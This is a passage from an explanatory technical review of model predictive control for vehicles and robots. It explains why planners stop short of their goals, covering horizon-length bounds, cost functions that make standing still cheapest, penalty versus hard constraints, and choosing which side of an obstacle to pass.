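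$$\alpha \times (\text{total cost of the drive}) \;\le\; V_N(x) \;\le\; V^*(x).$$

The second inequality holds because stage costs are never negative, so a shorter sum can't exceed the full one. The vehicle's total stage cost is therefore at most $V^*(x)/\alpha$, which is twice the optimum when $\alpha=0.5$. If the stage cost is positive everywhere except at the goal and grows with the distance from it, a finite total also means the vehicle must approach the goal.

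The vehicle waiting at the wall fails this test because its state does not change. $V_N$ therefore does not fall, so $\alpha$ is zero and the bound on the total cost is infinite.

Grüne and Rantzer rewrite the condition in a way that shows what the horizon has to do. Let $x^+$ be the state after the first action. The inequality holds if

$$V_N(x^+) - V_{N-1}(x^+) \;\le\; (1-\alpha)\,\ell(x,\mu_N(x)),$$

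so adding one more step to the end of the plan must cost less than the step just taken. A plan that brings the vehicle close to the goal passes, because its last steps are cheap. A plan that ends where it began doesn't.

To find a sufficient horizon in advance, one needs a number $M$ such that the cost-to-go is never more than $M$ times the cheapest possible stage cost in the same state:

$$V^*(x) \le M\,\min_u \ell(x,u)\quad\text{for every } x.$$

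$M$ has a plain meaning for a vehicle that can stand still. It is the number of steps of waiting that would cost as much as the whole journey. Grüne, Pannek and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of Unconstrained Nonlinear MPC Schemes with Time Varying Control Horizon*, prove that the closed loop is stable if

$$N \;\ge\; 2 + \frac{\ln(M-1)}{\ln M - \ln(M-1)},$$

which grows like $M\ln M$ when $M$ is large. They also show that as $N$ increases, the guaranteed $\alpha$ approaches 1 provided that $M$ is finite. The approach can be quick when $M$ is small. For $M=3\tfrac23$, Grüne and Rantzer's older formula guarantees a cost within 50% of the optimum at 12 steps, within 10% at 16 and within 1% at 23.

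In these theorems, the cost of each step depends on the state in which it starts, so in the wall example the starting cell adds another 10 to the total for every plan. The cost-to-go becomes 244 and the stage cost is 10. Their ratio, 24.4, is the largest anywhere on a small map, so $M$ is 24.4. When a plan's total includes the costs of $N$ states, only $N-1$ moves affect it. The published formulas give very different answers for $M = 24.4$.

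| Source of the bound | Charged states | Moves |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grüne and Rantzer | 153 | 152 |
| Grüne and colleagues, one action per plan | 78 | 77 |
| Grüne and colleagues, half of each plan carried out | 34 | 33 |
| Bound that also counts waiting as an option | 25 | 24 |
| What the vehicle actually needs | 25 | 24 |

The fourth row uses a step from *Model Predictive Control of Nonholonomic Mobile Robots without Stabilizing Constraints and Costs*, by Worthmann, Mehrez and colleagues. Their robot can always stand still, so the total cost of the best $i$-step plan is at most $i$ times the current stage cost. The bound is therefore the smaller of $i$ and $M$, multiplied by that stage cost, whereas the cruder formulas use $M$ for every $i$. This reduces the condition for a positive $\alpha$ to $N > M$, which means the plan must have more steps than the number of waiting steps whose total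 cost would equal that of the journey.

### Why the bounds ask for too much

Even the refined bound, which gives the right horizon for the wall, greatly underestimates performance. At 25 charged states it guarantees an $\alpha$ of only 0.026, so the drive's objective value could be as much as 38 times the optimum, yet the vehicle takes the optimal route. The guarantee improves to 1.5 times the optimum only at about 50 charged states.

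One reason is that $M$ depends only on the worst state in the map. A single cell behind a wide wall sets the horizon for the whole map, even if the vehicle is in open space nearly all the time. The proof also has to cover every sequence of stage costs compatible with $M$, and most of these sequences correspond to no real vehicle or obstacle.

The relaxed inequality is also sufficient but not necessary, as Pannek and Worthmann (2011) show in *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints*, using a linear system with two state variables. They ran MPC with a horizon of three from 128 starting points on a circle. A typical trajectory went quickly to the target, yet the inequality failed at some starting points. With a horizon of four, the inequality held everywhere. It also held with a horizon of three when they compared the planner's total every second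 step, so that the second step could offset a brief rise in the first.

Carrying out several actions before replanning uses the same slack, which is why the values in the third row of the table are so much lower than those in the second. But the vehicle then drives longer without feedback, which Pannek and Worthmann warn can make it less robust to disturbances. They suggest checking the inequality while the controller runs and replanning early when the check allows it.

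The theory is probably more useful to engineers for diagnosing problems than for designing a planner. Computing $M$ requires bounding the cost-to-go, and anyone who knows the cost-to-go well already has most of the information the planner lacks. Engineers can still use the ratio to identify the states that need attention, which are those where the current cost is low and the way to the goal is long.

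*On MPC without terminal conditions for dynamic non-holonomic robots* (2021) extends the analysis to vehicles that cannot stop instantly. It uses a four-dimensional vehicle model to show that a long enough horizon brings the vehicle to its target from any compact, convex set of states inside the maximal safe set. This result does not cover a region with a wall in the middle, because such a region is not convex.

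### When a longer horizon does not help

Extending the horizon from 1 step to 23 changes nothing for the vehicle at the wall. All of the improvement comes at 24 steps, so an engineer who tried only 5, 10 and 20 would reasonably conclude that the horizon was not the problem.

A longer horizon can even keep a vehicle from moving. Suppose the objective in the wall example counts only the distance to the goal at the end of the plan. With $N=15$, the vehicle has to leave at once to end its plan at distance 9. With $N=25$, it can wait for one step, spend 24 on the detour and still end at the goal, so waiting first and leaving first are equally good under this objective. If the solver chooses to wait, the same tie occurs in the next cycle, and if it always chooses to wait, the vehicle never leaves. Any small penalty for each step spent away from the goal would make leaving first the better plan.

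Lengthening a planner's horizon can also make its performance worse before making it better. Suppose a vehicle must choose between two roads and cannot switch later. The left road costs 4 in each of four steps and then arrives. The right road costs 5, 1 and 1, and then 30 to get out of a dead end. A one-step planner compares 4 with 5 and correctly goes left. A two-step planner compares 8 with 6 and goes right, as does a three-step planner. A four-step planner compares 16 with 37 and goes left again. Grüne and Rantzer mention an earlier result of this kind for linear systems, in which a longer horizon does not necessarily improve the performance of MPC with a terminal cost.

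There are also cases where no finite horizon is enough. One involves an ordinary robot with two driven wheels, which can't slide sideways. To shift 1 centimetre to the left, it can turn by 0.1 radians, drive 10 centimetres forward, turn back and reverse 10 centimetres. Lorenzen, Alamo and colleagues (2025) describe this manoeuvre in *MPC-based motion planning for non-holonomic systems in non-convex domains* and note that a shift of size $\varepsilon$ needs commands of size about $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

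Under a quadratic cost with all weights equal to 1, staying 1 centimetre off target adds $0.01^2 = 0.0001$ to the cost at each step. The four commands add about $4\times0.1^2 = 0.04$, as much as 400 steps of waiting. At 1 millimetre, they add as much as 4,000 steps of waiting. The ratio $M$ grows without limit as the robot gets closer to the target, so for any fixed horizon, the robot will leave a small enough offset uncorrected.

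Worthmann and colleagues avoid this by still squaring the sideways error but raising the other terms, including speed and turning rate, to the fourth power. The four commands then add about as much to the total cost as four steps of waiting, at either offset. They prove that a finite horizon suffices with this cost function.

Krendelsberger, Krauspenhaar and colleagues (2026), in *Model Predictive Control*, turn the idea into a general method. They derive the exponents from the vehicle's geometry, so that close to the target the planner penalises errors that need a manoeuvre more than errors the vehicle can correct directly. They prove stability near the target and demonstrate the method on a simulated articulated vehicle. The same ratio explains why a planner can miss a parking pose by a centimetre and why it can stop behind a wall, which is a much larger failure.

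### Vehicles trapped behind obstacles

A flat wall between the vehicle and the goal, like the one in the grid example, is enough to trap a short-horizon planner. A *concave* obstacle, one with a pocket like the inside of a U, is worse because the vehicle has to back out first. Adding arms five cells long to the ends of the original wall, pointing towards the vehicle, lengthens the detour from 24 steps to 34 and the necessary horizon from 24 to 43.

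Bellingham, Richards and How studied such entrapment in 2002 with simulated fixed-wing aircraft flying among no-fly zones. Their planner used mixed-integer linear programming, which can represent either-or decisions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, and find the best plan over all of them. An aircraft can therefore steer into a pocket while following the optimal plan for its short horizon, in which case a better solver would not help. To address this, they replaced the straight-line distance from the end of the plan to the goal with an estimate of the remaining flight time, which they found by searching a graph of the surroundings.

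Kuwata and How, in *Stable Trajectory Design for Highly Constrained Environments using Receding Horizon Control*, continued this line of work by using a simple model of the vehicle's dynamics for the near term and an approximate path model for the rest of the trajectory. This combination gives a good estimate of the cost-to-go and needs far less computation than planning the complete trajectory. However, the two models can be inconsistent, for example in how sharply they allow the aircraft to turn.

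Fox, Burgard and Thrun introduced the *dynamic window approach* for mobile robots in 1997. The robot considers only commands that would still let it stop before hitting anything, and picks the one with the best score for speed, clearance and heading towards the goal. This approach is safe by construction, but the robot can easily get stuck. Brock and Khatib later replaced the heading towards the goal with the direction of the shortest unobstructed path, and their robot drove consistently at up to 1 m/s.

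*A Convergent Dynamic Window Approach to Obstacle Avoidance* (Ögren and Leonard, 2003) shows that even this version can fail. Its counterexample is a long, narrow, T-shaped corridor. The robot starts at the left end of the crossbar, and the goal is at the foot of the stem. The score rewards speed, so the robot accelerates along the crossbar and reaches the junction too fast to turn. Depending on the weights, it either keeps moving away from the goal or brakes, comes back and overshoots again, indefinitely. This happens even though the robot always has the right map and the right direction to follow, because the score doesn't account for how fast it will be moving when it reaches the junction.

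Ögren and Leonard treat the dynamic window as a form of MPC and give it a quantity that has to keep falling:

$$V = \tfrac12\lVert v\rVert^2 + \tfrac{k}{\sqrt2}\,\mathrm{NF}(r),$$

where $v$ is the robot's velocity, $r$ its position and $k$ a constant smaller than the robot's maximum acceleration. $\mathrm{NF}$ is the *navigation function*, the length of the shortest path to the goal along a grid, interpolated so that it has no minimum anywhere else. Because $V$ includes kinetic energy, the robot cannot gain speed without paying for it in progress along the path. In each cycle it chooses among 36 combinations of nine possible first actions and four braking actions, and every combination ends with the robot at rest, so the braking part of the last plan serves as a fail-safe.

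Proving that the robot reaches the goal takes a separate argument. Whenever the robot stops, it next heads for the corner of its grid cell that is closest to the goal along the path, and the optimisation can only improve on that. It therefore never stops in the same cell twice, and the number of cells is finite. To keep the robot from slowing down forever without stopping, the controller forces a stop whenever $V$ has fallen too little within a set time. Together these facts put an upper limit on the travel time, though the limit is extremely loose. In a simulation with three large obstacles in a nine-metre square, the robot reached the goal without stopping.

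In this design, the plan only has to be long enough for the robot to brake to a stop, which takes 0.8 seconds at 1.5 m/s² from the simulated robot's top speed of 1.2 m/s. The navigation function accounts for everything further away. The proof assumes that the map does not change while the robot drives. In unknown territory, the robot treats unseen cells as free and recomputes the function when its sensors detect an obstacle in one of them.

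Lorenzen and colleagues demonstrated this problem directly in simulation. They placed a target 2.5 metres ahead of a small robot, with a two-metre-wide box in between whose front face was one metre from the start. The planner looked ahead ten steps of 0.2 seconds, so at the robot's top speed of 0.31 m/s a plan could cover at most 62 centimetres. The shortest way round the box is about 3.3 metres, or 54 steps. An established form of tracking MPC, given only the target pose, drove the robot up to the box, where it stayed, even though it had started out facing a way round. A standard terminal constraint that requires every plan to end at the target would avoid this, but the team judged the necessary horizon prohibitively long.

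Their own planner keeps the ten-step horizon and adds a reference path from a global planner. Each plan must end at rest on that path, and the cost function penalizes the part of the path still ahead. Between the start and end of a plan, the robot need not follow the path.

The proof that the robot reaches the target considers moving the plan's end point a short distance $\Delta$ further along the path. This lowers the penalty roughly in proportion to $\Delta$, while the extra effort is at most proportional to $\Delta^\sigma$ with $\sigma>1$. For a small enough $\Delta$, the penalty falls by more than the effort rises, so the robot can't settle anywhere short of the target. This cost function, too, uses fourth powers because $\sigma$ must exceed 1. With quadratic terms, a sideways shift would require too much extra effort.

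With the path in place, the robot reaches the target at every horizon tested, and a longer horizon lets it cut more corners and take a shorter route. The guarantee depends on a path that avoids the obstacles, and Lorenzen and colleagues leave a rigorous treatment of moving obstacles open. *Autonomous navigation with convergence guarantees in complex dynamic environments* (2025) partly addresses this problem. It combines MPC with a closed-form motion planner and proves that, under mild conditions, the robot avoids collisions and reaches its target among obstacles more complicated than separate convex shapes. The evidence so far comes from simulations of a wheeled robot.

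### What keeps the horizon short

If the horizon's length were the only problem, engineers could add steps until the plan covered the whole detour. Driving around the blocked street at 15 m/s would take 134 steps of 0.2 seconds, compared with the eight steps that Kong and colleagues' controller planned.

Computing time is the most obvious obstacle to a longer horizon. Pannek and Worthmann call the horizon the dominating factor in the computational burden of MPC. Gradient-based solvers handle extra steps fairly well, but they refine one route and don't search for others. Searching for other routes takes far more computation as the horizon grows. The vehicle on the grid has five actions per step, so a 24-step plan is one of about 60 quadrillion sequences, of which 12,870 follow a shortest route round the wall. A planner that drew sequences uniformly at random would need several trillion samples,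 on average, to find one of these. In mixed-integer planning, every further step adds a set of either-or decisions for each obstacle, and the worst-case search time grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

Longer steps reduce the number needed. At one second per step, 27 steps cover the detour, but the car moves 15 metres between planned states, which is too far to check for a collision with a parked car or to describe a turn into a side street. Using short steps at the beginning of the plan and long ones later is a reasonable compromise, similar to the near-term and long-term models of Kuwata and How.

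Sensing range also limits how far ahead a planner can usefully look. At 15 m/s, a vehicle covers a sensor's 100-metre range in 6.7 seconds, and any plan beyond that relies on a map or a guess. Ögren and Leonard's robot assumes that unseen space is free, so it at least goes to explore it. A more pessimistic assumption could keep it from ever finding an opening.

Prediction error limits how long a horizon is useful, even with faster hardware. *Robot Navigation with Model Predictive Equilibrium Point Control* describes the time horizon as an implicit statement of how far ahead the planner can predict. Other road users shorten this range. In *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control for Adaptive Cruise*, Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019) used a car-following MPC whose model keeps the car ahead at a constant speed. If that car is braking at 3 m/s², its predicted position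 is off by 1.5 metres after one second and by 37.5 metres after five. The model also left out a 0.2-second delay between command and response.

Errors of this size affect the end of the plan most, which is where the benefit of a detour appears. A planner with a longer horizon chooses its next action partly from predictions of where other cars will be up to 27 seconds ahead. If it allows for every position they might occupy, it may find no valid plan. If it uses a single forecast instead, the best route can change each time it replans, and the vehicle may start a detour and then abandon it.

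For the car behind the lorry, the map already shows the length and layout of the route round the block, and these will be the same in 27 seconds. Only the traffic is hard to predict. A long horizon forces the planner to model the route and the traffic in the same detail, whereas a short plan can end with an estimate of the remaining distance, which requires only the length and layout of the streets.

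## How the cost function can make stopping the cheapest plan

A vehicle can also stop short of its goal because stopping scores best under the planner's cost function. In that case, a longer horizon may not help.

To find the fault, an engineer can take a plan that does reach the goal, such as a recording of a human driver, and compare its cost with that of stopping under the planner's own cost function. If this plan has a lower cost than stopping over the planner's own horizon, the solver failed to find it. If its cost is lower only over a much longer horizon, the planner's horizon is too short. If its cost stays higher however long the horizon is, the cost function is at fault.

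Reiter and colleagues distinguish the cost of the real task from the cost that an MPC controller minimises, which only approximates it. Passengers want to arrive soon and unhurt, but the planner usually minimises a sum of squared errors, which solvers handle well. That sum may include no penalty for arriving late or never arriving.

### What different cost functions charge for standing still

| Cost function | What it charges for | Charge for standing still | When moving on begins to pay |
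|---|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking | Squared departures from a reference speed and path | Reference speed squared, every second | At once |
| Trajectory tracking | Squared distance from a point that moves along the path on schedule | Grows with the square of the delay | At once |
| Contouring | Squared distance from the path, minus a reward for each metre along it | None, but no reward either | At once |
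| Minimum time | Every second before arrival | The same amount every second | When the plan includes arrival |
| Economic, energy only | Energy used | Almost none | Never |

A delay affects the two tracking costs differently. With a reference speed of 10 m/s, the cost grows by 100 units per second while the car is stationary, however long it has waited. With a schedule, a car that has waited ten seconds is 100 metres behind its reference point, and the squared error is 10,000, so the cost strongly favours hurrying once the road clears. In *Penalty Functions for Handling Large Deviation of Quadrature States in NMPC*, Gros and Zanon note that engineers typically use quadratic penalties for such tracking, even though mechanical systems often must handle large deviations.

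Contouring, also called path-following control, removes the schedule. A simple version is

$$\ell = w\,d^2 - \rho\,v_s,$$

where $d$ is the distance from the path, $v_s$ is the speed along it, and $w$ and $\rho$ are weights. The car chooses its own pace and earns $\rho$ for every metre of progress. How closely it should follow the path depends on where the path came from. Lorenzen and colleagues let their robot leave the path because global planners generally can't produce an optimal one in finite time, especially when they have to respect the vehicle's dynamics.

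A minimum-time cost doesn't discourage waiting when the horizon is too short to reach the goal. In the earlier grid example, the shortest route round the wall takes 24 steps. With a horizon of 23, no plan reaches the goal, so waiting, circling and starting the detour all have the same cost. Engineers who want a car to drive fast with a short horizon therefore often reward progress along the track instead.

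An economic cost can be even worse. If the planner minimises only energy use, standing still is optimal at any horizon. Adding a time penalty solves the problem only if the plan reaches the goal within the horizon. Otherwise, moving and standing still incur the same time penalty, but moving also uses energy.

### A car behind a parked truck

Suppose a truck is parked at the kerb, leaving room to pass. A car's reference path runs down the middle of its lane, and its reference speed is 10 m/s. To pass the truck, the car has to drive at 5 m/s for four seconds, 3.5 metres to the side of that path. The other lane is empty. The car then returns to its reference path and speed, where its cost is zero. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that it can change speed and lateral position instantly.

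The stage cost, per second, is

$$\ell = (v-10)^2 + r\,d^2,$$

where $r$ is the weight on lateral error relative to the weight on speed error. Stopping costs 100 per second, or $100T$ over a horizon of $T$ seconds. Passing costs $25 + 12.25r$ per second for four seconds, a total of $100+49r$. For a horizon of at least four seconds, passing is therefore cheaper only if

$$T > 1 + 0.49\,r .$$

At $r=20$, the planner needs a horizon of more than 10.8 seconds to choose passing. With a five-second horizon, passing has a cost of 1,080 and stopping has a cost of 500, so the car stops. It makes the same choice in every later cycle because the situation hasn't changed.

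Either a longer horizon or a lower weight would get the car past the truck. A five-second planner passes if $r$ is below about 8.2. If $r$ is below about 6.1, a second of passing adds less to the total cost than a second of standing still, so the horizon no longer matters. A contouring cost has a similar threshold, $T > 2 + 4.9\,w/\rho$, because the reward for progress must outweigh the penalty for leaving the path.

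Moving the reference path works better than changing the weight. If the behavioural layer shifts the path 3.5 metres sideways for the length of the truck, the lateral error disappears and passing has a cost of 25 per second, compared with 100 for stopping. The planner then passes the truck whatever the length of its horizon, and the weight can stay high enough to keep the car in its lane elsewhere.

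Stopping is sometimes right, though. If the truck belongs to a courier who will drive off in eight seconds, waiting costs 800 and passing costs 1,080. The calculation above assumes the truck will stay for the whole horizon, so the right decision also depends on a prediction of how long it will stay.

Now suppose the software lowers the reference speed to zero whenever it detects danger, and the parked truck counts as danger. The speed term becomes $v^2$, so standing still has zero cost and every plan that moves the car has a positive cost. Lengthening the horizon, even to an hour, doesn't change this, and neither does changing $r$. The car has to wait until the danger signal clears, but the signal stays on because the truck stays parked.

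Lowering the reference speed only partway has a similar but milder effect. At a reference speed of 5 m/s, the car incurs no speed penalty while passing, but the penalty for stopping is only 25 per second. With $r=20$, the necessary horizon rises from 10.8 to 39.2 seconds. As the reference speed approaches zero, the necessary horizon grows without limit.

A safer design keeps the reference speed positive and uses constraints to stop the car. If the other lane is occupied, the constraints rule out passing and the car waits. When the lane clears, the cost function still favours driving on.

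### A car beside its parking place

Parking is a case where the cost function looks entirely reasonable. A car is level with its parking place and facing the right way, but a few centimetres too far to one side. Like the robot that had to shift 1 centimetre to the left, it can correct this only by first making its forward position and heading worse.

Müller and Worthmann (2017), in *Quadratic costs do not always work in MPC*, proved that MPC with a quadratic cost and no terminal cost or constraint can permanently stop a robot with two driven wheels short of its target. For any finite horizon, there are positions arbitrarily close to the target from which the only optimal plan is to stay put.

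A short calculation shows why. Let the robot start at a sideways offset $y_0$ with the correct heading. Let $q$ be the weight on its squared sideways error and $R$ the weight on its squared speed $v$ and turning rate $\omega$. For a plan of $T$ seconds, define the total effort as

$$E=\int_0^T (v^2+\omega^2)\,dt .$$

The robot moves sideways only if it both turns and drives, so its sideways shift can never exceed $TE/2$. This lowers the charge for sideways error by at most $q\,y_0T^2E$ over the plan, while the commands cost $RE$. Every plan that moves the robot is therefore more expensive than staying if

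$$q\,y_0\,T^2 < R .$$

With both weights equal to 1, the robot stays put at any offset under 4 centimetres if the horizon is five seconds, and at any offset under 1 centimetre if it is ten seconds. It may also stay put at somewhat larger offsets, because the calculation leaves out the penalties for temporary errors in heading and forward position.

Adding a quadratic terminal cost with weight $P$ changes the condition to $y_0\,(qT^2+PT)<R$. Even with $P=1{,}000$ and a five-second horizon, the robot stays put at any offset under 0.2 millimetres. In a companion paper, *On quadratic stage costs for mobile robots in model predictive control* (2017), Müller and Worthmann state that no terminal weight, however large, removes the problem. The same quadratic stage cost does work with an infinite horizon, because waiting forever would have infinite cost. Comparing the plan with a recorded one would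 therefore suggest that the horizon is at fault, although no finite horizon fixes the problem at every offset. The paper's remedies are a terminal cost of a different form or a non-quadratic stage cost.

Rosenfelder, Ebel and colleagues (2022), in *Model Predictive Control of Non-Holonomic Vehicles*, extended the proof to a simple car model and to robots pulling one or two trailers. With equal weights on all errors, the difficult starting positions are those where the error points in a direction the vehicle can't move in directly. They stress that this matters in practice, because engineers usually begin with a quadratic cost and lengthen the horizon until the controller works, and that procedure can fail for these vehicles.

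### Why changing the exponents helps

Under a quadratic cost, the manoeuvre becomes more expensive relative to waiting as the offset shrinks, and fourth powers on the other terms prevent this. Coron, Grüne and Worthmann (2019), in *Model Predictive Control, Cost Controllability, and Homogeneity*, explain why through scaling. Close to the target, where the heading error $\theta$ is small, the robot's motion is approximately

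$$\dot x = v,\qquad \dot y = \theta v,\qquad \dot\theta=\omega .$$

If all the commands of a one-metre sideways manoeuvre become ten times smaller, so do the forward movement and the turns. The sideways shift becomes 100 times smaller, just 1 centimetre, because it depends on the product of heading and speed. The cost that matches this scaling is

$$\ell = x^4+y^2+\theta^4+v^4+\omega^4 .$$

Every term falls by the same factor of 10,000, so the manoeuvre's total cost, measured in seconds of waiting, is the same at one metre and at one centimetre. A single horizon can therefore be long enough for both.

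Coron and colleagues show that the exponents in the cost only have to keep the same proportions, so $x^2+|y|+\theta^2+v^2+\omega^2$ would also work. The real robot differs slightly from the simplified equations, but the difference shrinks faster than the motion itself as the robot approaches the target. Coron and colleagues therefore prove that the robot converges if it starts close enough to the target and its horizon is long enough.

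Worthmann and colleagues had already compared the two costs in simulation. Their robot started 10 centimetres to the side of its target, with a horizon of 37 steps of 0.25 seconds each. Under the quadratic cost, the robot came close to the target but never reached it, and the planner's total cost stopped falling after about 12 steps. The robot did reach the target under the cost with fourth powers. Their theory required a horizon of 37 steps, but in the simulations four steps were enough from offsets of 1 centimetre to 1 metre, and 16 steps were enough from an offset of 0.01 millimetres.

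Those remaining errors might be too small to matter, but Krendelsberger and colleagues found a much larger one with an articulated vehicle, made of two bodies connected by a powered joint. The vehicle started two metres behind its parking position and one metre to the side, and planned ten seconds ahead. Under the quadratic cost, it had almost stopped after 20 seconds. At 100 seconds it was still 37 centimetres from the target, with its heading off by 13 degrees and its joint angle off by 34. With exponents suited to the vehicle's geometry, it was within a millimetre of the target after 52 seconds. This test used one starting position and one set of weights, and a weight of 5 has a different effect on a squared error than on a cubed one. Better quadratic weights might have brought the vehicle closer, although they could not have provided the missing guarantee.

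The new exponents give sideways errors priority near the parking place but little weight when the vehicle is across the car park. At ten metres, a forward error adds 10,000 to the cost because it is raised to the fourth power, while an equal sideways error is squared and adds only 100.

### Hard constraints and penalties

A soft constraint turns a limit into a penalty in the cost function, so the solver can return a plan even when none satisfies every limit. Model errors and disturbances can cause that situation, according to *Embedded nonlinear model predictive control for obstacle avoidance using PANOC* (2019). *Implementation of soft-constrained MPC for Tracking using its semi-banded problem structure* (2024) softens most limits this way but keeps the limits on the first command hard, because the actuators cannot exceed them anyway.

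The shape of the penalty affects whether the car obeys the constraint. Suppose that the car must stop at least half a metre behind the truck, and that the rest of its cost would fall by 100 for each metre it crept closer. This rate is the constraint's *Lagrange multiplier*. If the penalty is proportional to the violation, with a weight above 100 per metre, any violation raises the total cost, so the car stops exactly where a hard constraint would have stopped it. Such a penalty is called *exact*. A squared penalty is almost flat near zero, so a small enough violation lowers the total cost whatever the penalty's weight. With a weight of 1,000, the car stops 5 centimetres too close.

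Raising the weight on a squared penalty reduces constraint violation but never quite removes it. *Efficient Computation of Feedback Control for Constrained Systems* (2018) shows this with a simple moving mass, whose trajectory approaches the one under hard constraints as the penalty grows. It also notes that an approximate solution may be good enough, since the model is approximate too.

An exact penalty needs a weight at least as large as the largest multiplier the controller will encounter. According to *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015), this threshold is difficult to calculate because it requires searching every state from which the controller might have to plan. Choosing an enormous weight avoids the search, but if the weight is too large, the solver can no longer numerically detect changes in the original cost, including the part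 that rewards progress.

*Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) states the exactness theorem for convex problems, but the free space around a truck is not convex. From the multiplier, we can conclude only that a small violation doesn't lower the total cost. Suppose that oncoming traffic has closed the other lane, and that driving straight through the truck would add a penalty of 1,000 at each of three steps. Stopping adds 100 per second, so extending the horizon beyond 30 seconds makes the planner more dangerous, because the collision then has a lower total cost than stopping.

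Penalties can also make the car stop when it has a permitted way past an obstacle. A hard constraint or an exact penalty adds nothing to the cost of a plan that stays within the limit. Many designers add a clearance penalty that begins well before the limit, to keep the car from passing too close to obstacles. If that penalty adds 200 per second while the car is beside the truck, the cost of passing rises by 800, and the necessary horizon at $r=20$ rises from 10.8 to 18.8 seconds.

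### A penalty-based planner that never arrived

Penalties seem to have failed at both jobs in an experiment with a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. In *BC-MPPI*, Ezeji, Ziegltrum and colleagues (2025) had it fly to a target among 3 to 15 stationary and moving obstacles. They compared three versions of MPPI, the sampling-based form of MPC. The ordinary version discarded samples that broke a constraint. The penalty version kept them and added 1,000 to their cost. The new version, BC-MPPI, used a neural network to estimate the probability that a sample would satisfy the constraints, and multiplied the sample's weight by that probability.

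The penalty version did not reach the target in any tested scenario. It also flew closer to the obstacles than BC-MPPI and collided more as the number of obstacles grew. The other two versions' tracking errors differed by centimetres, and of these two, BC-MPPI had fewer collisions in the most complex scenes. Ezeji and colleagues conclude that penalties alone are not enough to enforce safety.

That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. The penalty was fixed at 1,000, with no reported search for a better value. In MPPI's weight formula, that penalty multiplies a sample's weight by $\exp(-1000/\lambda)$, which is about 0.00005 at $\lambda=100$ and far less at smaller values of $\lambda$. Unless $\lambda$ was very large, the penalty version should have given violating samples almost no weight, much like the version that discarded them. A complete failure with only a few stationary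 obstacles therefore suggests a problem elsewhere in the cost function, the settings or the code.

The distance measure used in the penalty may have contributed to the collisions. The penalty applies when the drone's distances from an obstacle's center along the three axes add up to less than $r$. If $r$ is the radius of a spherical obstacle, the penalized region is an octahedron inside the sphere with only 32% of its volume, so the drone could fly through the rest of the obstacle without penalty.

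The neural network also predicted poorly. It explained only 8% of the variation in constraint violations on test data, so accurate predictions are unlikely to be the reason for BC-MPPI's advantage. The experiment is good evidence that a badly set penalty can leave a vehicle neither safe nor successful. A fair test of penalties would tune each version with the same effort and compare them in new scenes.

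### What tuning can and cannot fix

Tuning is difficult partly because the weights relate quantities with different units. In the truck example, $r=20$ means that being one metre off the path is as bad as being about 4.5 m/s off the reference speed. Few engineers would have a firm opinion about whether that is right, so in practice they choose a value, watch the car drive, and adjust it.

A value of $r$ that works in one scene may fail in another. With $r=5$, a five-second planner passes the truck described above. On a narrower street, the car might have to pass at 3 m/s, which takes almost seven seconds. Each second of passing then adds 49 to the cost for speed and about 61 for lateral error, a total of 110, compared with 100 for standing still. The five-second plan ends before the pass is complete, so stopping has the lower total cost and the car stops. Lowering $r$ to 4 gets the car moving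 again, but also makes it more likely to drift out of its lane on a bend to keep up its speed.

Trying every combination of cost weights takes too long. Five weights with ten candidate values each give 100,000 combinations, and a one-minute simulation of each would take 69 days on a single computer. The results would also apply only to the horizon and scenes tested. In MPPI, the overall scale of the costs matters too. Multiplying every cost weight by ten leaves the optimal plan unchanged, but it has the same effect on the sample weights as dividing $\lambda$ by ten.

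Some failures persist whatever weights the engineer chooses. When the reference speed is zero, stopping adds nothing to the cost, whatever the other terms are, and the proof by Rosenfelder and colleagues covers every quadratic cost with positive weights. In both cases, the cost function needs a different form, or the planner needs a terminal cost that reflects the manoeuvre still to come. Once the form is right, learning from the real task can help choose the parameters. Some researchers argue that learned policies outperform MPC mainly because they can optimise the real task directly.

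## When the solver or the predictions leave no way forward

A vehicle can also stop even when its horizon is long enough and its cost function favours moving on. The solver may fail to find the better plan, or the planner's predictions of where people and other vehicles will go may rule it out.

### Left or right of an obstacle

Suppose a post stands in a vehicle's way, and the vehicle's centre must pass at least one metre from it, on either side. Let $y$ be the vehicle's sideways position in metres as it passes, with the post at $y=0$ and positive values to the left. Beyond the post, the road bends to the right, so the planner minimises the objective $(y+0.8)^2$. Without the post, the best position would be $y=-0.8$. The objective is 0.04 if the vehicle passes on the right at $y=-1$, and 3.24 if it passes on the left at $y=1$.

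A gradient-based solver that starts from $y=1.2$ lowers the cost by moving the plan to the right until it reaches the constraint at $y=1$. From there, every small change either raises the cost or breaks the constraint. The better plan is two metres away, on the far side of the post.

Paths on the two sides belong to different *homotopy classes*. *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* (de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues, 2024) defines two paths with the same start and end as being in the same class if one can be continuously deformed into the other without touching an obstacle. For moving obstacles, it treats time as an extra dimension, so crossing in front of a pedestrian and crossing behind are in different classes. Even without paths that loop around obstacles, there can be $2^M$ classes for $M$ obstacles, or 1,024 for ten pedestrians.

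Convex approximation can remove the other classes from the problem. If the solver replaces the constraints with linear ones around a guess that passes the post on the left, $|y|\ge 1$ becomes $y\ge 1$, and even a perfect solver for this simplified problem can't find the route on the right.

Reusing the previous plan as the starting guess, known as a *warm start*, saves computing time and keeps the vehicle from swerving from one side of an obstacle to the other between planning cycles. It can also make a poor choice of side persist for as long as the obstacle is there.

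Lee, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control*, show how much the choice of side can matter. Their simulated vehicle drove at 2.5 m/s along a corridor with three gates, each made of two fixed obstacles 2.6 metres apart. The vehicle needed 3.4 metres including its safety margin, so it had to go round every gate. One controller solved a separate problem for each of the 16 ways to pass up to four nearby obstacles on the left or right, then used the solution with the lowest objective value. With this controller, the vehicle arrived in 52 seconds.

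Another controller had the same vehicle model, cost function and eight-second horizon, but a neural network chose the side on which to pass each obstacle. The network evaluated each obstacle without information about its neighbour and chose the side that led into the gap. The vehicle stopped in front of the first gate and remained there until the 150-second time limit. The horizon was long enough for the other controller, although to an observer this failure looks exactly like horizon myopia. Because the constraints fixed the side in this experiment, it shows that a wrong side can leave the vehicle stuck, but not how often a solver would choose a wrong side without those constraints.

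### Ways to search both sides

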